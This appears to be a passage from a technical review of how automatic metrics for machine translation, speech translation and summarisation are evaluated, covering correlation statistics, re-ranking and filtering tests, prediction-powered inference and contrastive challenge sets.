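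A predictor can do well on both system-level and utterance-level correlation without judging the quality of individual recordings. Suppose 60% of the variance in listeners' scores comes from differences between synthesisers, and a program recognises which synthesiser made each recording and returns that synthesiser's average score. Its system-level correlation is 1 and its utterance-level correlation is √0.6, or about 0.77. But it gives every recording from the same synthesiser the same score, so it cannot tell which of them are bad.

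Speech translation follows WMT more closely. The International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) ran a metrics task in 2026 in which programs rated translated speech without a reference, using the audio or a transcript. Its *Speech Translation Metrics track* specifies τ-b within segments and soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) across systems.

The organisers supplied recorded conference talks in English, with German and Chinese translations, as development data. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (Züfle, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes about 5,560 rated segments from four systems. Given human transcripts, the text metric COMETKiwi had an average τ-b of 0.346 and an SPA of 0.877. On the same transcripts, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5 Omni had a τ-b of 0.404 and an SPA of 0.641, so it was better within segments but much worse across systems. Its SPA for Chinese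 was only 0.326. Four systems form six pairs, so a judge that was certain about all six and wrong about four would score about 0.33.

System-level results from so few systems did not carry over to the test data. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026), in *HydraQE*, entered a model with three output layers, or heads. One learned from human ratings and the other two from the scores of MetricX and XCOMET. The figures for English–Chinese are:

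| Metric | τ-b, development | τ-b, test | SPA, development | SPA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head trained on human ratings | 0.399 | 0.336 | 0.692 | 0.981 |
| Head trained on MetricX | 0.393 | 0.329 | 0.901 | 0.971 |
| Head trained on XCOMET | 0.371 | 0.329 | 0.346 | 0.987 |
| SpeechQE (baseline) | 0.318 | 0.233 | 0.934 | 0.961 |
| BLASER 2.0 (baseline) | 0.268 | 0.203 | 0.677 | 0.882 |

The head with the worst SPA on the development data had the best SPA on the test data, while the order of the metrics by τ-b hardly changed. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier had noticed that SPA on the development data varied widely during training, but they still gave the MetricX head a quarter of the weight in their main entry to improve SPA. On the test data, averaged over both languages, that entry did worse at both levels than the head trained only on human ratings.

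A good segment-level correlation does not show that a metric uses the audio. Züfle and colleagues tested this with English recordings whose French, Spanish or Italian translation depends on the speaker's gender. Each recording has one translation with the correct gendered forms and one with the wrong forms. After training on human ratings, Qwen2.5 Omni had the study's highest τ-b (0.499) when it received both audio and transcript, yet it scored the correct translation higher in only 6% to 8% of cases. Ties count as errors in this test, so it probably gave both translations the same score in most cases. Züfle and colleagues note that the training data contain very few examples in which the voice matters.

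Metrics for speech-to-speech translation are at an earlier stage. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) correlates metrics with human scores at system level and ranks them by the average absolute value of Spearman's ρ. COMET, applied to an automatic transcript of the output, leads with 0.82. Using absolute values allows error rates to be ranked beside quality scores, but it also rewards a metric that orders the systems backwards. With ten systems, a metric unrelated to quality would average about 0.27 instead of 0.

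*S2SCORE* (2026) introduces a metric that works directly on audio and was trained on XCOMET's scores. The paper correlates the metric with human adequacy ratings in five language pairs, and also with MetricX-24 and XCOMET. Only the correlation with human ratings tests agreement with people, while the correlation with XCOMET mainly tests whether the training succeeded.

### Ratings with several aspects

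When raters score several aspects, a metric can correlate with one of them without measuring it. Good summaries tend to be good in most respects. A metric that detects only overall quality will therefore also correlate with coherence. If its Pearson correlation with overall quality is r_xq, and coherence ratings correlate with overall quality at r_cq, then its expected correlation with coherence is

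$$r_{xc} = r_{xq}\, r_{cq}$$

With values of 0.6 and 0.7, the metric correlates with coherence at 0.42. A paper could present that as evidence of a coherence metric.

In SummEval, ratings of different aspects are strongly correlated. Across the 17 entries' average expert scores, the Pearson correlation is 0.85 between coherence and relevance and 0.97 between consistency and fluency. The second figure is largely due to two weak systems that scored badly on both aspects.

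Density is an example of a confounded metric. It is a simple statistic, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. In Fabbri and colleagues' comparison, density had a system-level τ of 0.65 with consistency, higher than all but two of the quality metrics. Copied sentences are usually true to the article, so density can rank these systems without checking facts. It would fail on a system that copies accurate sentences into a misleading order, or on one that paraphrases faithfully.

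Human raters and language models can both let one impression influence their scores on every aspect. In SummEval, the crowd workers' scores were similar on all four aspects even where the experts saw clear differences. In one example from Gao and colleagues' ChatGPT study, three experts gave a summary of a football story an average of 1 for consistency and 3 for fluency, while ChatGPT, asked for all four grades at once, gave it 2 on every aspect. In the 2023 study of GPT-4's within-system correlations, GPT-4 also marked summaries down for reasons unrelated to the aspect it was rating.

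Later results suggest that models distinguish between aspects to some extent. *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT* (2025) reports Pearson correlations with human ratings of 0.41 on relevance and 0.21 on coherence for GPT-4o-mini, and 0.20 and 0.35 for GPT-4.1-nano. If both models detected only overall quality, the one that detected it better should have led on both aspects, but each model led on one.

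A *partial correlation* estimates how much of the agreement on one aspect remains after allowing for overall quality:

$$r_{xc \cdot q} = \frac{r_{xc} - r_{xq}\, r_{cq}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xq}^2)(1 - r_{cq}^2)}}$$

For the metric in the example, the numerator is 0.42 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0, as it should be. But the correction works fully only if the ratings of overall quality contain no error. If their reliability is 0.7, the two correlations with overall quality shrink to 0.50 and 0.59, and the partial correlation is 0.18, although the metric still measures nothing specific to coherence.

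A simpler check is to correlate the metric's coherence scores with the human ratings of every aspect. If the scores correlate as strongly with the relevance ratings as with the coherence ratings, the result is not evidence that the metric measures coherence. Computing the correlations within each article does not remove this problem, because the better summaries of an article are often better on several aspects at once.

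A version of this problem occurs in translation within a single MQM score, and Shayegh and Kazemi address it by reweighting systems. In summarisation, each aspect has its own score, but the definitions of the aspects vary. Dai and colleagues note that SummEval's instructions for consistency have raters judge whether a summary reproduces *all* the facts accurately, while a 2022 benchmark for factual consistency leaves out personal and social statements. A metric's correlations with "consistency" on two data sets may therefore measure agreement with different judgements.

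## What a segment-level correlation says about using a metric

A correlation that is high enough for one use of a metric can be far too low for another. The correlation averages over all the outputs in the data, but a team uses a metric to make particular decisions, such as which candidate to keep or which translation to publish. Researchers have therefore designed tests that imitate these uses and count how often the metric leads to the right decision.

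| Use | Agreement that matters | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of several outputs for one text | within segments, at the top of the ranking | how often the metric picks the output that people rated best |
| Publish or reject single outputs | across segments, at one threshold | precision and recall |
| Choose between two systems | averages without bias towards either system | comparison with human ratings of the same systems |
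| Reduce the number of human ratings | score differences between two systems | share of ratings saved |
| Stand in for a human rater | closeness to the raters' scores | alternative annotator test |

Perrella, Proietti and colleagues proposed the first two tests in their 2024 paper *Beyond Correlation: Interpretable Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics*, which scores metrics by accuracy in re-ranking candidates and by precision and recall in filtering. These scores are easier to interpret than a correlation because they measure how well a metric works for decisions a user would make.

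### Choosing the best candidate

In re-ranking, the order of the rejected candidates does not matter, so accuracy is the share of segments on which the metric's top choice is also the output that people rated highest. Choosing at random can be a high baseline. For example, if 6 of 15 translations are error-free, a random choice is right 40% of the time.

A within-segment correlation gives a rough estimate of the gain from re-ranking. Suppose the metric and human scores of the candidates follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, and the human scores have a standard deviation of σ. The candidate with the highest metric score is then better than the average candidate by

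$$\text{expected gain} = r\,\sigma\,m_n$$

Here m_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen.

If a metric with r = 0.40 picks the best of sixteen candidates whose human ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, its choice will be rated on average about 7 points above the mean candidate, compared with 18 for a perfect metric. But WMT's correlations are based on outputs from different systems, which usually differ more than candidates from one system. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, restriction of range lowers r to 0.21, and the gain falls to about 2 points.

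Accuracy also doesn't measure how serious a mistake is, since choosing a translation with a misplaced comma counts the same as choosing gibberish. Reporting the average human score of the chosen outputs as well would show how much the mistakes lower quality.

### Filtering single outputs

For filtering, *precision* is the share of published outputs that deserved publication, and *recall* is the share of deserving outputs that the filter published. Both can be lower than we might expect from a pooled correlation. Suppose a team wants only the best tenth of its translations and publishes the tenth with the highest metric scores, so that precision and recall are equal. If the metric scores and human ratings are normally distributed, both are 27% at a pooled r of 0.40, 39% at 0.60 and 56% at 0.80, compared with 10% for random selection.

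Moving the threshold trades precision for recall. The table compares three invented filters on 1,000 translations, 100 of which are error-free.

| Filter | Published | Error-free among them | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes nothing | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 90% | 0 |
| Strict threshold | 30 | 24 | 80% | 24% | 92% | 0.41 |
| Loose threshold | 200 | 80 | 40% | 80% | 86% | 0.50 |

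The Matthews coefficient, the main measure in WMT's 2026 task of finding error-free segments, is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

TP and FP are the numbers of error-free and flawed outputs that the filter published, and FN and TN are the numbers of error-free and flawed outputs that it held back. When a filter publishes nothing, the formula is undefined and is usually set to 0. Plain accuracy ranks the filter that publishes nothing above the loose one, so it is a poor measure when error-free outputs are rare.

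The loose filter has the higher Matthews coefficient, but 120 of the 200 translations it lets through contain errors. A company that publishes without human review would prefer the strict filter, while a team looking for training data might accept the loose one. WMT (2026) planned to report precision and recall as secondary measures, which lets users make that choice themselves.

The task rules match the conditions of real use fairly well. Participants could not use reference translations, and a translation that ignored an instruction supplied with the text counted as flawed. One baseline labelled every segment as not error-free, as in the first row of the table. WMT warned participants not to apply the cut-off of 85 to human scores from other protocols without checking it.

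A threshold can be hard to set even for a metric that separates good and bad outputs well. Garland and Berger compared prompts using the *ROC curve*, which plots, at every possible threshold, the share of error-free segments that a filter accepts against the share of flawed segments that it accepts. The area under the curve is the probability that a random error-free segment scores higher than a random flawed one. Like a correlation, this area doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

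Two of their systems had almost the same ROC curve, but one's Matthews coefficient fell much faster as the threshold moved away from its best value. Their final system was cheap to run. It used GPT-5.4 without extra reasoning, and scoring the whole 2026 test set took 68 million tokens (pieces of words) of input and 11 million of output.

Catastrophic translations are harder to filter with a threshold because they can be very rare. Suppose a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other outputs. If 20% of the outputs are catastrophic, its precision is 92% and its F1 score is 91%. If only 1% are, the same filter's precision is 31% and its F1 score is 46%.

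This may partly explain why F1 varied widely between languages in WMT's 2025 test. It cannot explain why the second rater clearly beat every metric on Bhojpuri and Serbian, because people and metrics judged the same outputs. The organisers chose each metric's threshold on the test data, so the metrics would probably do worse in practice.

### When another program uses the translation

Human ratings may also be the wrong target for a filter. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (2022) tested metrics on translations used as input to three kinds of program, which tracked what a user wanted in a dialogue, answered questions, or turned sentences into formal commands. For each translated sentence, the researchers checked whether a metric's classification of good or bad matched the program's success or failure. All the metrics, including chrF, COMET and BERTScore, had a negligible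 correlation with the program's success.

The study predates current metrics, but there is a more general reason to expect a weak link between metric scores and task success. An awkward phrase lowers a human rating but may not affect a program that only needs the name of a restaurant, and a program can fail even on a perfect translation. So a metric that agreed completely with translators could still predict task success badly. Testing the metric against the task avoids this problem, but the result holds only for that task and program.

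### Comparing two systems

Comparing systems requires a metric that is not biased towards any of them. A good correlation on one set of systems does not guarantee that the metric is unbiased on another, especially if the metric's underlying model has changed.

In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent reports high correlations for one version of its metric, TransRubric, but ranks translation models with another. The correlations come from a test on the WMT 2026 data with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge. For the rankings in the rest of the report, Tencent averaged the scores of two other judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5.

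DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in its reasoning mode, came first in that ranking with an average of 94.09, almost 2 points ahead of the next model. Under GEMBA, which used a different model as the judge, it came fourth, 0.57 points behind the leader. A bias in the judge towards its own model's translations would produce this pattern, but DeepSeek may also be better on qualities that TransRubric weights more heavily. Human ratings of a sample of the outputs would help to distinguish these explanations.

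### How many human ratings a metric can save

Combining a metric with a human sample removes the bias. The method that Gao, Sicilia and Shi use for this is called *prediction-powered inference*. People rate both systems' outputs on L segments, and the metric scores those segments and U others. Let h be the difference between the two systems' human scores on a segment, and d the difference between their metric scores. The estimate of the true human difference is

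$$\hat{\delta} = \bar{h}_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\,(\bar{d}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{d}_{\text{rated}})$$

The bars are averages, and λ is a number that sets how much weight the metric gets.

Suppose people rate 100 segments and system A leads by 3 points. The metric puts A ahead by 4 points on those segments and by 6 on thousands of others, which suggests that the rated sample was slightly unfavourable to A. With λ = 0.5, the estimate of A's lead becomes 3 + 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 4.

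If the rated segments are a random sample, the metric's average difference is the same on both sets apart from sampling error. The term in brackets therefore averages zero, however biased the metric is, and the estimate stays unbiased. Its variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\delta}) = \frac{\text{Var}(h)}{L} - \frac{2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(h,d)}{L} + \lambda^2\left(\frac{1}{L}+\frac{1}{U}\right)\text{Var}(d)$$

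This is a quadratic in λ, and the value that minimises it is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(h,d)}{(1+L/U)\,\text{Var}(d)}$$

Putting λ* back into the variance gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\delta}) = \frac{\text{Var}(h)}{L}\left(1 - \frac{U}{L+U}\,r^2\right)$$

where r is the Pearson correlation between h and d. With human ratings alone, the variance would be Var(h)/L. When U is much larger than L, the metric therefore cuts the variance by a share of r². Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of rated segments, the team can also keep the same precision with r² fewer of them. A correlation of 0.5 saves about 25%, so 300 rated segments do the work of 400. Saving half the ratings takes a correlation of 0.71.

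The *Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio* (PPSR) is the average of r² over all pairs of systems. Gao and colleagues computed it for 25 to 35 metrics on each of six WMT data sets. The table shows the metric with the highest PPSR for each data set. The last column, calculated from their variance figures, gives the approximate saving from having people rate both systems on the same segments instead of different ones.

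| Data | Best metric | System-level r | PPSR | BLEU's PPSR | Saving from using the same segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German 2022 | MetricX | 0.94 | 15.5% | 1.3% | 56% |
| English–Russian 2022 | MetricX | 0.95 | 13.5% | 1.4% | 64% |
| Chinese–English 2022 | COMET-22 | 0.94 | 9.3% | 0.5% | 56% |
| English–Chinese 2023 | COMETKiwi | 0.99 | 18.6% | 0.3% | 14% |
| Japanese–English 2023 | COMETKiwi-XXL | 0.99 | 10.1% | 1.6% | 15% |
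| Czech–Ukrainian 2024 | MetricX-24 | 0.92 | 12.4% | 4.3% | 36% |

A metric with a system-level correlation of 0.99 may thus save only a tenth of the ratings. On four of the six data sets, giving raters the same segments for both systems saves far more than the best metric does, and the two savings can be combined.

Metrics with the same system-level r can also save very different shares of the ratings. On the Japanese–English data, XLsim and COMETKiwi-XXL both have a system-level r of 0.987, but XLsim saves 5.6% of the ratings and COMETKiwi-XXL saves 10.1%. PPSR depends on how well a metric tracks segment-to-segment changes in the gap between two systems, so its ranking of metrics is closer to PDP's than to those of system-level statistics.

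However, PPSR is not the square of PDP. On the English–Chinese data, COMETKiwi's PDP is 0.600, which squares to 0.36, but its PPSR is 0.186. PDP includes the steady gap between a strong and a weak system, which any reasonable metric detects. PPSR's correlation for each pair of systems leaves out that pair's average gap, because the human sample already measures it.

A negative correlation saves as many ratings as a positive one of the same size, because λ* is then negative and the formula reverses the sign of the metric's differences before using them. The saving depends on how strongly the metric's segment-level differences correlate with the human ones. The metric REUSE had a system-level r of −0.65 on English–German, but its PDP was only −0.07 and it saved 0.8% of the ratings.

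Gao and colleagues also counted how many ratings each comparison of systems needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with and without a metric. Across metrics, PPSR correlated with the number of ratings saved at 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the data set. Intervals based on GEMBA scores alone were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Adding the human sample brought this close to 95%.

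PPSR separates metrics well compared with system-level statistics. With PPSR, 2,461 of 2,821 pairs of metrics differed significantly, compared with 2,227 for system-level Pearson and 1,981 for SPA. When the researchers recomputed the rankings on random samples of 100 to 1,000 segments, PPSR's rankings stayed closer to the full-data rankings than those of any system-level statistic. PPSR uses the individual segments for every pair of systems, while system-level Pearson uses only 11 to 17 averages.

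Noisy human ratings limit the savings. If half of the variance in h is rating error, even a perfect metric saves no more than 50%, because it cannot predict the error. The usual significance test is also unreliable with few rated segments. In simulations with 20 segments, its false positive rate was as high as 12.3% instead of 5%. A permutation version stayed close to 5%.

### Replacing a human rater

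No correlation has a natural cut-off above which a metric can replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a pass-or-fail test for language models that grade text. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. For numerical scores, it works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, measure how far the model's score is from the remaining annotators' scores, using the root of the mean squared difference. Do the same for the annotator left out.
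3. Count the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator is at least as close as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance ε.
5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for multiple tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of a model than a human annotator. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, so a model can pass against an expert even if it is somewhat less often the closer of the two.

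Suppose three annotators score a translation 80, 70 and 60, and one model gives it 72. A second model always scores 20 points lower than the first, so it gives 52 and has the same correlation with the human ratings.

| Annotator left out | Annotator's distance from the other two | First model's distance | Second model's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 15.8 | 8.6 | 13.9 |
| 70 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 20.6 |
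| 60 | 15.8 | 5.8 | 23.5 |

The first model is closer than two of the three annotators, and the second is closer than only one. A constant error of 20 points would be harmless when comparing systems, but not if the model's ratings were used alongside human ones.

The required correlation also depends on how well people agree with one another. These results come from models that received no worked examples in the prompt:

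| Data | Average Pearson between annotators | Model | Model's Pearson | Annotators beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval summaries | 0.74 | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0 of 3 |
| Quality of prompts | 0.41 | GPT-4o mini | 0.46 | 12 of 13 |
| Images of skin lesions | 0.77 | GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0 of 6 |
| Images of skin lesions | 0.77 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.73 | 6 of 6 |

A correlation of 0.46 is enough on one data set, while 0.67 is not enough on another. On the lesion images, one model beats all the human raters and another beats none, though their correlations differ by 0.06.

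Testing whether a model is at least as close to the human raters as a random annotator also has weaknesses. On SummEval, Mistral 7B had a Pearson correlation of only 0.12, yet it was at least as close as a random annotator on 62% of items, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to an uneven spread of grades. When most summaries get high grades, a model that gives high grades indiscriminately is usually close to the raters, so users of the test should check the correlation too.

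Adding four worked examples to the prompt helped on SummEval. With random sets of 100 items, GPT-4o mini went from beating no annotators to beating 77% of them on average, while its correlation rose only from 0.49 to 0.60. The examples probably showed the model how the raters used the scale. All the models in the study date from 2024, so the procedure will stay useful longer than the pass rates.

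Many data sets have no fixed group of annotators who rate every item. In WMT's 2026 ratings, for example, hundreds of people shared the work. *AltRA-Test* (2026) handles such data by drawing several human ratings for each item, replacing one with the model's rating and checking whether agreement within the group gets worse. About 100 items are often enough, and language models passed in about half of the cases. Each item still needs several human ratings, which most of WMT's 2026 outputs do not have.

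### Contrastive challenge sets

A high correlation can hide a serious weakness if the relevant error is rare. Suppose a metric matches the human scores exactly, except that it doesn't penalize a missing "not". If 1% of outputs have this error, human raters deduct 5 points for it, and the human scores have a standard deviation of 10, the metric's pooled r is still about 0.999.

A *contrastive challenge set* tests for one kind of error at a time. Each item has a source text, a correct translation and a nearly identical translation with a known error. The metric's result is the share of items on which it scores the correct version higher. In this example, the metric would give both versions the same score every time and get 0%. The gender test for speech translation metrics was a contrastive challenge set, and the model with the best segment-level correlation almost never scored the correct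 form higher.

Challenge sets need no quality ratings, but someone who knows both languages has to write or check the items. Their results do not show how often the error occurs in real translations. They also do not show how heavily the metric penalizes it, since a metric passes an item even if it lowers the score by only 0.001 for a reversed meaning.

Other challenge sets are not contrastive. Knowles and colleagues included empty strings and text in the wrong language or a mixture of languages. A metric may be given such text in use, but a sample of output from good systems rarely contains it. In 2026, WMT invited challenge sets for predicting scores, marking errors and detecting error-free segments. It mixed the items into the test data sent to all participants, then returned the metrics' scores for analysis to the people who had built the sets.
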